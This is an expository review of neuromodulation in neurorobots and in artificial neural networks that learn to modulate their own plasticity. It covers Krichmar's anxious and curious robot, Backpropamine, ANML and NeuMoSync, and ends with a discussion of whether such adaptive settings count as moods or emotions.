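Krichmar (2010), in *Neurorobotics*, defines a neurorobot as a robot that performs a task in a real environment, can sense and act on that environment, and has a simulated nervous system, modelled to some degree on the brain, that controls its behaviour.

In Lee and colleagues' agent, "noradrenaline" is a name for a formula that yields β. In a neurorobot, noradrenaline comes from simulated cells with inputs and outputs. The designer decides what excites these cells and which other cells they influence, but doesn't have to make them control β. An experimenter can also cut a connection or slow the removal of a chemical, much as surgery or a drug might in an animal. Krichmar and Hwu (2022), in *Design Principles for Neurorobotics*, stress that researchers can record and disturb every part of such a nervous system, which nobody can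 do with a living brain.

### Krichmar's framework and Doya's list

Jeffrey Krichmar, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, published a framework for the four neuromodulators in 2008. Each responds to a different kind of event, such as a reward, a threat or something new, but a burst of any of them makes the animal act decisively.

The lecture slides *Cognitive Anteater Robotics Laboratory (CARL)* (Krichmar, 2015) reproduce a 2012 description of the mechanism, in which a burst of these chemicals amplifies sensory signals and the competition between possible actions relative to the brain's ongoing internal activity. A bird that slightly favours fleeing over feeding would then flee at once instead of hesitating. A high β also makes slight preferences decisive, so in Doya's terms bursts of all four chemicals would briefly raise β. Doya had assigned β to noradrenaline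 alone.

| Neuromodulator | Doya's term | Main role in Krichmar's robots |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | δ | responds to possible rewards and new objects, promotes approach |
| Serotonin | γ | responds to threats and costs, promotes withdrawal |
| Noradrenaline | β | directs attention to new or unexpected events |
| Acetylcholine | α | directs attention and helps to filter out distractions |

The two lists are largely compatible, because Doya's describes what a chemical changes and Krichmar's mostly describes what triggers its release. For example, a threat could raise serotonin, which could then change γ. But the lists lead to different robot designs. Krichmar objected in 2010 that robots controlled by reinforcement learning respond to expected reward and neglect attention, novelty and threat.

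### The first robots

In *Neuromodulation as a robot controller* (2009), Cox and Krichmar turned the framework into a strategy for controlling robots. Their robot CARL had an aluminium shell with mouse ears, whiskers and a tail. According to New University's *CARL and the Brain* (2009), it roamed over 25 floor tiles that lit up in four colours. It had learned that green was good and red was bad, so it looked for green tiles, avoided red ones and ignored blue and magenta.

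In this model, bursts of dopamine or serotonin make the choice of action decisive, and without a burst the choice is more arbitrary. CARL ignored blue and magenta, which fits the framework because neither colour signalled anything good or bad. However, an ordinary learner that had found green rewarding and red punishing would also ignore them. At that stage CARL's brain had systems for reward and punishment but not yet for attention and uncertainty.

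A much simpler algorithm followed in 2012, in which acetylcholine and noradrenaline together filtered incoming events. When Krichmar impaired the filter, irrelevant events distracted the robot and it switched behaviour constantly.

### A robot in an open field

Researchers often study anxiety with the open-field test, in which they put a mouse in an unfamiliar arena. The mouse typically stays near its nest or follows the walls before it ventures across the middle. Krichmar (2013), in *A neurorobotic platform to test the influence of neuromodulatory signaling on anxious and curious behavior*, ran a version of this test with a small wheeled robot called CarlRoomba. A plywood wall enclosed 3.7 square metres of floor, the robot's docking station served as its nest, and a cardboard column with a picture stood in the middle.

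The robot's network has only 12 neurons. Three of them register events:

| Event | What sets it off | Chemical it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Object | the laser finds something narrow less than a metre away | dopamine |
| Light | the camera image is more than 50% bright | serotonin |
| Bump | the robot hits something or comes within 20 cm of it | both |

Another three neurons, one for each event, form the acetylcholine and noradrenaline filter. One neuron releases dopamine and one releases serotonin. The last four represent frontal brain areas, and each controls one behaviour. Dopamine excites the two neurons for heading into open space and approaching an object, which Krichmar classes as curious behaviours. Serotonin excites the two for following the wall and finding the docking station, which Krichmar classes as anxious.

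About once a second, the network goes through these steps:

1. The filter checks whether an event is new. An event's connection to the filter drops to a quarter of its strength with every second the event continues, then recovers over about 25 seconds. By the published equations, a new event gets through for about three seconds, after which the robot stops responding to it as news.
2. An event that gets through multiplies the background level of its chemical by 1.25. Otherwise the background level L drifts back towards 1, following L ← L + (1 − L)/τ, where τ fixes how slowly the chemical fades.
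3. The dopamine and serotonin neurons each compute an activity of 1/(1 + e^(−2I)). The input I is L − 1, plus 0.5 if a relevant event is present, minus any inhibition. Serotonin inhibits dopamine, but not the other way round.
4. The four behaviour neurons compete. Their connections excite and inhibit one another equally, so these effects cancel out until the filter becomes active. The filter then strengthens the inhibition and the input from dopamine and serotonin, which lets one neuron win.
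5. If the most active behaviour neuron exceeds 0.67, its behaviour takes over. Otherwise the robot carries on as before. Krichmar set the threshold so that a new behaviour would start four or five times a minute.
6. The active behaviour neurons inhibit the chemical that excites them, which signals that the robot has dealt with the event.

The robot's response to an event depends on the background levels of serotonin and dopamine. At the start of a trial, serotonin is at 2 and dopamine at 1. If we leave out the inhibition in step 6, a bump then gives the serotonin neuron an activity of 0.95 and the dopamine neuron 0.29, which favours the wall or the docking station. If serotonin has drifted back to 1 and several encounters with objects have raised dopamine to 2, the same bump gives 0.73 for serotonin and 0.82 for dopamine, which favours exploring.

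### Raising and lowering serotonin and dopamine

Each trial lasted 240 seconds and was dark except for 10 seconds of light about halfway through. The light stood in for a stressful event, since rodents usually prefer the dark. Krichmar altered the simulated chemicals by changing τ, ran five trials per condition, and measured the share of each 10-second period that the robot spent in curious and anxious behaviours.

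| Condition | τ for dopamine | τ for serotonin | Behaviour after the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 50 | 50 | near the walls or dock for 50 seconds, mostly exploring by 100 seconds |
| High serotonin | 50 | 150 | anxious until the trial ended |
| Low serotonin | 50 | 1 | a short anxious response, then much more exploring than controls |
| High dopamine | 150 | 50 | still responded to the light, but explored more than controls |
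| Low dopamine | 1 | 50 | considerably more anxious than controls |
| No inhibition of serotonin by the frontal neurons | 50 | 50 | anxious until the trial ended |
| No inhibition of dopamine by the frontal neurons | 50 | 50 | more exploring, and no response to the light in about half of the trials |

The values of τ explain much of this. With τ at 50, half of any excess serotonin decays in about 34 seconds. With τ at 150 this takes 104 seconds, so nearly half of the excess would remain at the end of the trial even if nothing else happened. Krichmar writes that the high-serotonin robot never recovered from the light, but the trial lasted only two minutes. Since serotonin drifts back towards 1 in every condition, a longer trial might well have shown a late recovery.

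High dopamine changed behaviour less than high serotonin did, probably because serotonin inhibits dopamine in the network but not vice versa. Krichmar treats this as a prediction that the anxious system partly suppresses the curious one. Experimenters could test this by checking whether raising serotonin changes how long mice spend in the open more than raising dopamine does.

### What "anxious" and "curious" rest on

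Krichmar labelled the programs before the robot moved. The main measure records which of the four programs was running, not where the robot was. Serotonin excites only the two programs labelled anxious, so it was to be expected that more serotonin would produce more "anxious" behaviour. The movements don't justify the word either. The two programs, following walls and returning to the dock, were demonstration routines supplied with the robot, and robotic vacuum cleaners do both.

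The timing is better evidence, because the robot stayed withdrawn long after the light went off, whereas a simple reflex would have ended with the light. An event in one part of the trial also affected how the robot later responded to unrelated bumps and objects, somewhat as half an hour on a raised platform affected how mice behaved in a different box. This leaves open whether the state should be called an emotion. Krichmar also designed the persistence into the robot, by choosing control settings so that an important event would raise the background level for a long time.

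The robot's behavior is also less like that of mice than it seems. The mice in the experiment Krichmar used for comparison were responding to a new place, whereas the robot was responding to a flash of light. The robot was cautious at the start because serotonin had been set to 2. Krichmar describes the robot as growing familiar with the arena, but the network stores no memory of the place, so serotonin would fall in the same way even if the robot had been there a hundred times. A simple test would be to return the robot to the same arena the next day. We would expect a mouse to be bolder on its second visit, but the robot would start again from the same levels.

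Drugs and lesions provide a more demanding comparison, because they can show whether the robot and the animal change in the same direction after a similar intervention. The results are mixed:

- Mice that lack one type of serotonin receptor, 5-HT1A, spent less time in the centre and were less likely to approach a new object. The receptor acts as a brake on serotonin neurons, so Krichmar compares these mice to the high-serotonin robot. But *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions* describes a model in which the same receptor lets serotonin quieten neurons in the prefrontal cortex, so losing it is not equivalent to having more serotonin.
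- Cocaine, which raises dopamine, made rats more active and more inclined to explore new objects. The high-dopamine robot also explored more.
- Reducing serotonin through diet makes people less averse to harm, in line with the low-serotonin robot, but it made rats more anxious in the open field.
- Damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, the area corresponding to the neurons that restrain serotonin in the robot, did not make rats more anxious in the open field. It did so only in tests where the rats had learned to fear something.

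Krichmar reports both mismatches. For the diet experiment, Krichmar suggests that the procedure lowers serotonin by only about 40% in rats but by 80 to 90% in people, and that a more moderate change to τ might resolve the difference. This seems unlikely to work, because a smaller reduction in serotonin should still shift the robot towards exploring, only by less, while the rats shifted in the opposite direction. The lesion result is a clearer problem because the robot and the rats differed in the test that the robot was built to imitate. Krichmar suggests adding learning to the model so that it can distinguish learned fear from unlearned caution.

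These words have also confused people outside the laboratory. A 2014 news report called the work an attempt to build "neurotic" robots and described one that would not cross the room until it felt at ease. Krichmar's slides show the report under the heading "It's called Neurorobotic not Neurotic".

### Games, hormones and other robots

CarlRoomba doesn't learn from reward, so its simulated dopamine doesn't represent a prediction error. Krichmar's group also built agents that do learn. *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions* describes one that played a game in which two players each choose to fight for a resource or offer to share it, and both risk injury if both fight. A dopamine signal tracked the expected gain and a serotonin signal tracked the expected loss from fighting. When the experimenters disabled the serotonin signal, the agent almost always fought.

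In this agent, dopamine and serotonin had opposing effects even though neither inhibited the other. This happened because the action that could win the whole resource in the game was also the one that could lead to injury. The direct inhibition in CarlRoomba may therefore be unnecessary.

After a diet that lowered their serotonin, people then played against the agent, including through a robot. Some became more aggressive and others less. Disabling serotonin had made the simulated player more aggressive, so the model describes some people better than others.

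Lola Cañamero has taken a related approach with simpler robots. *Introducing Neuromodulation to a Braitenberg Vehicle* (French and Cañamero, 2005) describes a mobile robot that forages using a simple model of neuromodulation. A Braitenberg vehicle is a robot whose sensors drive its motors almost directly, so a small change in those connections can alter where it goes. Krichmar and Hwu cite later work by Cañamero, Hiolle, Lones and others on trade-offs such as coping with stress or keeping calm, and note that both hormones and neuromodulators regulate many of these.

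Hormones travel through the blood and usually act more slowly than a burst from a neuron, so they are natural candidates for modeling states that last minutes or hours. The background levels in CarlRoomba already behave somewhat like hormones, since they rise with events, fade gradually, and change the response to later events. With a much larger τ, the same equation could represent something closer to a mood.

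Other robot studies have focused on one or two of these chemicals. Oros and Krichmar (2012) modelled acetylcholine's role in attention on a phone-controlled robot. Muhammad's *Neuromodulation Based Control of Autonomous Robots on a Cloud Computing Platform* implemented neuromodulatory control with simulated neurons that communicate in brief pulses, as real ones do. *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia* (2024) adds dopamine to a robot model of the basal ganglia, a group of brain structures, including the striatum, that helps animals select actions.

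Doya's group used its own two-wheeled robot, the Cyber Rodent, to study several neuromodulators. The robot searched the floor for battery packs and exchanged information with other robots by infrared. But Krichmar wrote in 2013 that nobody had implemented Doya's full scheme in a behaving robot. A 2011 study by Khamassi and colleagues came fairly close by combining learning from a dopamine-like error with an exploration setting linked to noradrenaline.

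### Patience in navigation

Researchers have also modelled serotonin's link to patience, the basis for Doya's assignment of γ, in robots. In *Neuromodulated Patience for Robot and Self-Driving Vehicle Navigation*, Xing, Zou and Krichmar (2019) had a six-wheeled robot visit a series of points in a park, navigating by a phone's satellite positioning and compass. The points were 50 to 60 metres apart, and the robot had to come within 20 metres of each. If its simulated patience ran out before it reached a point, it skipped to a random later one.

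The team based the robot's patience on the Miyazaki group's later idea that serotonin makes an animal surer that a reward will come, rather than on a discount factor. The robot began each search 95% sure that it would reach the point when serotonin was high, and 50% sure when it was low. The team assumed that successful searches took 40 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 20 seconds.

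The formula printed for the chance of waiting would make the robot less patient as serotonin rises, the reverse of the published curves, so it probably contains an error. Bayes's rule shows how the idea should work. If p is the initial confidence and F is the share of successful searches that would have ended by now, the remaining confidence is

p(1 − F) / (1 − pF)

After 68 seconds F is 0.92, so a robot that began 50% sure is now only 7% sure, while one that began 95% sure is still 61% sure. The second robot's confidence falls to 4% after 97 seconds. These two times match the team's results in a flat park, where it ran six trials at each level:

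| Serotonin | Points skipped in six trials | Average time before skipping |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 68 seconds |
| High | 2 | 97 seconds |

In a second park, hills and tall buildings made the robot's positioning unreliable. The robot had high serotonin in all four trials there, but each time it gave up on a point after about 98 seconds. Extra patience does little to help when the robot cannot find its way. In one further trial, a neural network that had learned to follow the pavement helped the robot reach every point. That trip took 6 minutes 40 seconds, compared with an average of 6 minutes 1 second when the robot took shortcuts. One trial is too few to estimate how much following the pavement helped.

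Xing and colleagues were not trying to outperform other navigation methods, and they did not compare the robot with one that gives up after a fixed time. A timer set to 68 or 97 seconds might have produced nearly the same behaviour. A serotonin-like signal would have an advantage if it changed with circumstances, for instance by lowering patience as the battery runs down, but in these trials the experimenters set the level in advance. The team suggests that the network that learned to follow the pavement could eventually learn to set the serotonin level too.

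## Neural networks that learn to modulate their own plasticity

Krichmar decided in advance that simulated serotonin would excite wall-following and dopamine would excite exploration. Machine learning researchers have built neural networks in which training determines what such signals do. They give the network an output signal that can change how its own connections learn, then train the whole network to do well at a task. These networks often learn faster or forget less than similar networks without the signal. But the trained signals are hard to interpret. In one experiment, the same kind of network responded to reward with a positive signal in one run and a negative signal in another.

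### Connections that change with use

An artificial neural network passes numbers between simple units called neurons, and each connection multiplies the number it carries by a weight. Engineers usually set the weights by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the network's error. After training, they normally freeze the weights.

Miconi, Clune and Stanley (2018), in *Differentiable plasticity*, let part of each connection keep changing. The strength of the connection from neuron i to neuron j is

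w + pH

where w is an ordinary fixed weight and H, the Hebbian trace, records how much the two neurons have recently been active together. The name refers to Hebb's rule, which holds that a connection strengthens when one neuron repeatedly helps to make another fire. The plasticity coefficient p determines how much the trace counts. (The paper calls it α, but it is not the learning rate.) At every step the trace changes as follows:

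H ← (1 − η)H + ηxᵢxⱼ

Here xᵢ is the sending neuron's activity at the previous time step, and xⱼ is the receiving neuron's current activity. η sets how quickly the trace changes, just as the learning rate sets how quickly a value estimate changes.

The trace starts each episode at zero and changes throughout it, while w, p and η stay fixed. Between episodes, gradient descent adjusts w, p and η so that the network performs better over a whole episode. Miconi and colleagues compare this outer training to evolution and an episode to a lifetime. In a bird, for example, evolution could determine which connections can change, and the bird would then use them to learn during its lifetime which bush has berries.

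The team tested the idea on memory for random patterns. In each episode, the network saw five new patterns of 1,000 bits, then had to complete one of them with half of it blanked out. After about 200 training episodes, it got fewer than 1% of the bits wrong. The team could not train a network without plastic connections to do this. On a much easier version with two 50-bit patterns, an LSTM (a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores and forgets) needed 2,050 neurons and about 500,000 episodes, while a plastic network needed 51 neurons and about 2,000 episodes. Researchers already knew that plastic connections suit this task, so the size of the advantage is weak evidence of how much they would help on other tasks.

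### A plasticity signal that the network produces itself

With a fixed η, a network records irrelevant events as readily as important ones. Miconi, Rawal and colleagues (2020), in *Backpropamine*, replaced η with a signal M(t) that the network computes afresh at every step:

H ← clip(H + M(t)xᵢxⱼ)

The clip function keeps H between −1 and 1. In the simpler tasks M(t) also lies between −1 and 1, and it depends on the network's current activity, which reflects recent inputs, actions and rewards. Gradient descent adjusts the weights that produce M(t) along with all the others, so nobody has to specify when M(t) should be high.

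Suppose one neuron in the bird's brain responds to red leaves with an activity of 0.8, and another, which drives approach, has an activity of 0.5. Their product is 0.4. If the connection has w = 0.3, p = 0.5 and H = 0, an M of 0.5 raises H to 0.2 and strengthens the connection from 0.3 to 0.4. An M of −0.5 weakens it to 0.2, and an M of 0 leaves it at 0.3.

The direct version has difficulty with delay. If the berry arrives two steps later, when both neurons are silent, their product is zero and M(t) cannot change the connection. The second version therefore adds an eligibility trace, E, a short-lived record of which connections were recently active:

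H ← clip(H + M(t)E)

E ← (1 − η)E + ηxᵢxⱼ

With η at 0.5, the joint activity sets E to 0.2, and E fades to 0.1 one step later. If the berry then produces an M of 0.5, H rises by 0.05. Miconi and colleagues based this version on experiments in which dopamine changed connections that had been active within roughly the previous second.

They tested both versions on a task with four cues, each a random 20-bit string. One cue was the target. On each trial, the network saw two cues in succession, had to report whether the target was among them, and received a reward of 1 or −1. It had about 15 trials to work out which cue was the target before the next episode introduced four new ones. Across ten training runs, networks with either version learned the task, while plastic networks without M(t) and ordinary recurrent networks failed.

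When the team used the same four simple cues in every episode, plastic networks without M(t) also succeeded, though more slowly. The signal seems to help most when a network has to memorise unfamiliar stimuli while learning which one brings reward.

In the second task, an agent searched a small maze for an invisible reward. Each time it found the reward, it was moved to a random place and had to find its way back. The reward stayed in one place for each 200-step episode and then moved. Networks with M(t) again collected more reward than plastic networks without it, but here the unmodulated networks could also learn.

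The third task was to predict the next word in a collection of English texts. The usual measure is perplexity. A perplexity of 100 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words. All four small models had the same number of trainable parameters.

| Small language model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Ordinary LSTM | 104.26 |
| With plastic connections | 103.80 |
| With M(t), direct version | 102.65 |
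| With M(t) and an eligibility trace | 102.48 |

The total improvement is under 2%, and the difference between the last two models could be due to chance (p = 0.066). In a larger model with 24 million parameters, the direct version reduced perplexity from 62.48 to 61.44. These gains are small but consistent, and show that a plasticity signal can be useful even when there is no reward.

### Gating activity instead of plasticity

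A modulating signal can also change what neurons do at the moment. Beaulieu, Frati and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Continually Learn*, used two networks, one to classify images and one to modulate it, in a system called ANML. For every image, the modulating network produces a number between 0 and 1 for each neuron in one layer of the classifier and multiplies that neuron's activity by it. *Meta-Learning with Sparse Experience Replay for Lifelong Language Learning* (2020), which extends the method to language tasks, writes this as

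output = g(e(x) · h(x))

where e is the first part of the classifier, h the modulating network and g the classifier's last part.

Gating a neuron's activity also gates learning. If a neuron has an activity of 0.8 and its gate is 0.1, it passes on 0.08. Gradient descent changes each outgoing weight in proportion to the activity that passed through it, so the weight changes only a tenth as much as it would with the gate fully open. Beaulieu and colleagues argue that gating activity is better than modulating plasticity alone, because if someone's cycling and chess circuits were both active during a chess game, they would play worse even if neither circuit learned anything.

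ANML uses a modulating network to reduce catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. After training on 963 kinds of handwritten character, ANML learned 600 new kinds one after another, from 15 examples each, and then recognised 63.8% of new examples of them. An earlier method with a similar training procedure but no modulating network recognised 18.2%, or 44.2% when the researchers let it change only its last layer. ANML had avoided most of the forgetting, since it reached only 71% when it received the same examples in shuffled order, where forgetting was not a problem.

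The gates reduced the share of active neurons in the layer from about 53% to 6%, although the team had not rewarded sparse activity. Different images activated different neurons, so new learning interfered less with earlier learning.

Besides using gating, the team reset some of the last layer's weights to random values before each new character during training. *Reset It and Forget It* (2023) finds that ANML's accuracy on one transfer test was 67.0% with this resetting and 41.5% without it. We therefore cannot credit the modulating network with all of ANML's success, although resetting does not explain ANML's lead over the earlier method, which also used it.

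Vecoven, Ernst and colleagues (2018), in *Introducing Neuromodulation in Deep Neural Networks to Learn Adaptive Behaviours*, modulated how strongly neurons respond to their input. A recurrent network reads the history of actions and rewards and produces a short list of numbers, z, which it sends to every neuron in a second network. If z is a single number, a neuron with input x produces

σ(z(sx + b))

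where s and b are fixed for that neuron and σ is a function that limits the output. With s at 0.5, b at 0.1 and x at 0.4, the neuron's output is 0.6 when z is 2 and −0.6 when z is −2. One shared signal can thus reverse some neurons, silence others and change what the whole network does, while every weight stays the same.

In one test, an agent had to point at a target, but its view was shifted by an unknown amount that changed between episodes. It earned an average of 4,534 points per episode, compared with 4,679 for the best possible strategy. On average, the modulated networks learned faster than ordinary recurrent networks of similar size on this task and two navigation tasks. However, an ordinary recurrent network with a different layout did just as well on the pointing task.

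### Modulated networks since 2024

More recent systems use more signals or larger networks. *Synergistic pathways of modulation enable robust task packing within neural dynamics* (2024) describes a recurrent network in which information about the current task changes both the strength of connections and the excitability of neurons. This information comes from outside the network, so the network does not have to detect when the task has changed.

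*Enabling Robust In-Context Memory and Rapid Task Adaptation in Transformers* (2025) brings a self-produced signal to the transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. Along with each prediction, the model outputs a number η(t) that controls a set of temporary weights:

temporary weight ← (1 − η(t)) × temporary weight + η(t) × p × proposed change

The model keeps 90% of each temporary weight when η(t) is 0.1 but only 10% when η(t) is 0.9, so a strong signal erases old information as well as storing new. By contrast, M(t) in Backpropamine controls only what the network adds. *Titans* (2025) describes a memory module that also changes its own parameters while in use, but it uses a formula to calculate how surprising each input is, which determines how much the module stores.

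The most detailed recent results come from Razavi Rohani, Khajavi and colleagues (2026), in *NeuMoSync*. They studied loss of plasticity, the tendency of networks to become worse at learning after a long series of tasks. A controller receives the current input and a summary of each neuron's past activity, then sends four numbers to every neuron. Two of them mix the neuron's current weights, θ, with a slow average of its past weights, φ:

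weights in use = aθ + cφ

The other two change how the neuron responds to negative input and add a constant to its output. Ordinary gradient descent trains the controller and the main network together, without a separate phase of training on many tasks.

The table shows average final accuracy in per cent. Continual Backprop keeps a network plastic by resetting parts of it, and MAML trains a network's starting weights so that the network can learn new tasks quickly.

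| Series of tasks | NeuMoSync | Continual Backprop | ANML | MAML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with arbitrary labels | 64.7 | 38.2 | 14.3 | 21.6 |
| Handwritten digits with arbitrary labels | 58.7 | 36.4 | 12.3 | 20.2 |
| Photographs with swapped labels | 92.8 | 90.1 | 30.4 | 92.4 |
| New classes from CIFAR-100 | 78.7 | 72.4 | 80.1 | 75.3 |
| New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 86.4 | 83.2 | 88.2 | 88.0 |

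NeuMoSync has a large advantage only when the labels are arbitrary and the network has to memorise them. ANML does slightly better on the two series with new classes, but it needs prior training that NeuMoSync does not. NeuMoSync's speed on later tasks came mostly from what it had learned on earlier ones, and it did not learn unusually fast from a random start.

When the task changed and errors rose sharply, the average size of a fell at once. A smaller a reduces both the influence of the current weights and the gradient that reaches them. This response looks less like that of the Doya-DaYu agent, which speeds up learning after a change, and more like Doya's suggestion that an animal should sometimes discard what it has learned after an abrupt change. Because the errors were larger, we cannot tell from the fall in a whether the weights changed faster or more slowly overall.

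In other systems, researchers still specify what the signal responds to. Daram, Yanguas-Gil and Kudithipudi (2020), in *Exploring Neuromodulation for Dynamic Learning*, cite Doya's list of four roles, but in one of their networks the modulating layer receives only the output error and regulates how fast weights change. Another of their networks learned to distinguish five characters with 98.8% accuracy after seeing one example of each. *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* (2026) uses reward itself as the modulating signal and designs the network's connections through simulated evolution. It reports state-of-the-art results on continuous control tasks, so a trained modulator is not always necessary. *AutoHebb* (2026) does train one, a control subnetwork that turns feedback into a learning signal for the rest of the network.

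### A learning rate that no parameter holds

A recurrent network that keeps learning after researchers freeze its weights can also change how fast it learns. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) tested such a network on a task in which the odds of reward were stable in some periods and changed often in others. People learn faster in the changeable periods, and so did all eight separately trained copies of the frozen network. About 37% of the network's neurons tracked how changeable the odds were. The learning rates that the team estimated from the network's choices were thousands of times higher than the rate of 0.00005 used to train its weights.

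A simplified neuron illustrates how this can happen. Suppose its activity, h, follows the rule

h ← fh + (1 − f)r

where r is the latest reward and f is a gate. This is the bird's learning rule with α equal to 1 − f. In an LSTM, the gate depends on the activity of other neurons. If neurons that respond to frequent change lower f from 0.9 to 0.7, the effective learning rate rises from 0.1 to 0.3. In the real network, many neurons share this work, so no single parameter holds α.

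Training included both stable and changeable problems, so the network could learn when to adjust its learning rate. The result shows that general training on varied problems can produce an adaptive learning rate, but it does not show that a network would develop one in a world that never varied.

Wang and colleagues propose that dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex in this way, and that the cortex then learns through its own activity. In a variant of the model, the network received the prediction error δ as an input instead of the reward. The network's weights were frozen, yet when the team artificially raised or lowered that input, its choices shifted much as animals' choices do when experimenters stimulate or block dopamine neurons. A change in behaviour after such an experiment therefore does not prove that dopamine changed any connections.

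This makes Doya's proposal harder to test, because a brain could adapt α through cortical activity alone, with no chemical that represents α. A chemical could also alter α indirectly by changing that activity.

### How widely each signal acts

The signals differ in how many numbers they contain and in what those numbers change.

| System | Modulating signal | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropamine, cue and maze tasks | one number for all plastic connections | plasticity |
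| Backpropamine, language task | one number per layer | plasticity |
| Plastic transformer | one number | storing and erasing temporary weights |
| Vecoven and colleagues | a short list sent to every neuron | response to input |
| ANML | one number per neuron in one layer | activity, and through it plasticity |
| NeuMoSync | four numbers per neuron | weights in use, response and output |

Backpropamine's single number comes closest to a chemical that reaches the whole brain. It changes only plasticity, though in many places, whereas fear changes attention, heart rate and readiness to act together. NeuMoSync changes several processes, but with separate signals for each neuron.

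In early trials with the small language model, Miconi and colleagues found that one signal per layer worked better than one for the whole network or one for each neuron. Wilson, Cussat-Blanc and colleagues (2018), in *Neuromodulated Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, used simulated evolution to find rules that adjust learning in each layer during training. The best rules treated different parts of the network differently. These results favour a level of control between a single signal for the whole network and a separate signal for each neuron.

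In the larger language model in *Backpropamine*, each layer produced one number, which the network multiplied by a trained factor for each neuron. If the layer's number is 0.5, a neuron with a factor of 1 gets a learning rate of 0.5, and one with a factor of −0.4 gets −0.2. This resembles a chemical that reaches many neurons but affects them differently because their receptors differ.

Coordination also seems to matter. When Razavi Rohani and colleagues removed the controller and let every neuron learn its own fixed settings, performance fell sharply. Performance also fell, from 64.7% to 47.5% on the photographs with arbitrary labels, when the controller did not apply the same function to every neuron. A shared rule can therefore be useful even when its output differs from neuron to neuron.

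Training did not produce separate counterparts of dopamine, serotonin, noradrenaline and acetylcholine in any of these systems. *Improving the adaptive and continuous learning capabilities of artificial neural networks* (Mei, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues, 2025) recommends building networks with several interacting modulators. It notes that several chemicals contribute to the same task in the brain, and illustrates the approach with a network that combines dopamine-like reward signals with noradrenaline-like flexibility. The researchers chose these roles in advance. A better test of Doya's list would be to train a network with four unlabelled signals and see whether they came to control different settings.

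### Looking for persistence and valence

A mood-like signal would outlast the event that caused it and would differ between good and bad circumstances. Some of the trained signals persist somewhat and others respond somewhat to whether outcomes are good or bad, but none does both.

The list z in Vecoven and colleagues' agents is the best example of persistence. In the pointing task, z varied at the start of an episode, settled as the agent discovered how its view was shifted, and then stayed almost constant. In another task, reaching one target earned the agent 100 points and reaching the other lost it 50. The team froze z after the agent had learned which target earned points, and the agent kept heading for that target. When they swapped the targets, the agent headed for the bad one until they unfroze z.

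So z can hold a lasting state that governs behaviour, though it mostly represents which task the agent is in, not how well things are going. A bird's memory of which side of the valley has berries today is also a lasting state, but we would not call it a mood.

Signals that respond to reward tend to be brief. In the cue task, M(t) often went negative just after the network received its reward, and in two runs it swung from strongly positive to strongly negative. Some networks responded to a positive reward with a negative M(t), and others did the reverse.

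Both can work because if we reverse the sign of M(t) and of every plasticity coefficient p, each trace H also reverses, so pH and the network's behaviour stay the same. A negative M(t) therefore does not mean that something bad has happened. To look for valence, researchers would have to examine whether the signal strengthens or weakens what the network has just done.

Miconi and Kay (2023), in *An active neural mechanism for relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly*, analysed a network that had to learn the order of up to nine unfamiliar items by comparing two at a time. After seeing only neighbouring pairs, such as A before B and B before C, it could also place A before C. The network modulated its plasticity with a single scalar signal, which had two separate bursts in each trial.

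The first burst came with the feedback but did not depend on whether the answer was right. It was negative early in the episode and rose gradually over the trials. The experimenters reset the network's activity before every trial, so only its plastic connections could have carried this change from one trial to the next. The change lasted through an episode, as a mood might, but because it did not depend on success or failure, it was more like a schedule that adjusts the learning rate with experience.

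The second burst, one step later, was strongly negative after a wrong answer and positive or close to zero after a right one. It determined which way the network shifted its estimates of the items' ranks. Of these signals, it comes closest to valence, but it was over by the next trial and functioned as a prediction error rather than a mood.

The network also learned its own way to handle delay. Training set η close to 1, so the eligibility trace retained almost nothing of past activity. Instead, the network reactivated a coded version of the items it had just seen, along with others it had previously seen beside them, in time for the second burst. One piece of feedback could then change its estimates for items that were not on display. After learning two separate lists, the network could join them into a single order once it saw the last item of one paired with the first item of the other.

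A single burst can thus affect what a network learns about several related things. The wheel-of-fortune experiments looked for a broader effect in people, testing whether a windfall changed how they learned about unrelated slot machines. Researchers could give a trained network a similar windfall and check whether its modulating signal stayed altered over the next trials, and whether this changed how it learned about new cues.

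## Whether settings adapted by context are emotions, moods or only controls

Some agents change their settings when their circumstances change, and some of their designers call the result an emotion or a mood. The argument for doing so is short:

1. An emotional state is a response to an evaluated situation that changes many processes at once and for some time.
2. Some agents adapt their settings in this way.
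3. So these agents have something like emotional states.

The definition has good support in psychology and philosophy, although it needs some additions. The claim about agents is weaker because most agents change only one or two processes.

Adding "-like" to an emotion's name doesn't make the conclusion much easier to defend. *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* explains that researchers who write "fear-like" take no position on whether the animal consciously experiences the state. An agent's state would still have to do what fear does to count as fear-like.

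### Theories behind the definition

The philosopher Laura Sizer's account of mood suits meta-parameters best. *Towards a computational theory of mood* (Sizer, 2000) rejects the usual method of explaining moods through beliefs and judgements. Sizer's dissertation, *A Theory of Moods and Their Place in Our Science of Mind* (2000), identifies moods with biases in basic operations such as memory and attention. Moods affect how an animal thinks, whatever it is thinking about. A gloomy bird might notice hawks sooner than usual and remember its bad visits to a wood more easily than its good ones, without believing that the wood is bare.

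A learning rate is similar. An α of 0.3 applies to whatever the bird learns and isn't about the bush or the tree.

Sizer also argues that moods are cognitively impenetrable, a term from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. Roughly, a process is cognitively impenetrable if beliefs cannot change it in a way that makes sense given their content. For example, people who know they have no reason to be gloomy often stay gloomy. The best self-tuning agents arguably fail this condition. The Doya-DaYu agent calculates its learning rate, α, from the uncertainty of its own estimates, so the information it has directly determines how fast it learns. A slow average of reward is closer to Sizer's idea, because it can keep exploration high for a while after the agent has found a good site.

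Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987), in *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Emotions*, describe the mind as a set of semi-independent processors, each with its own goal. These processors need to be coordinated, because two might each wait for the other, or feeding might compete with escape. In their theory, some signals between processors carry content, such as which procedure to run next. Emotion signals spread to all the processors without carrying content, much as a hormone would, and put the whole system into one of a few modes.

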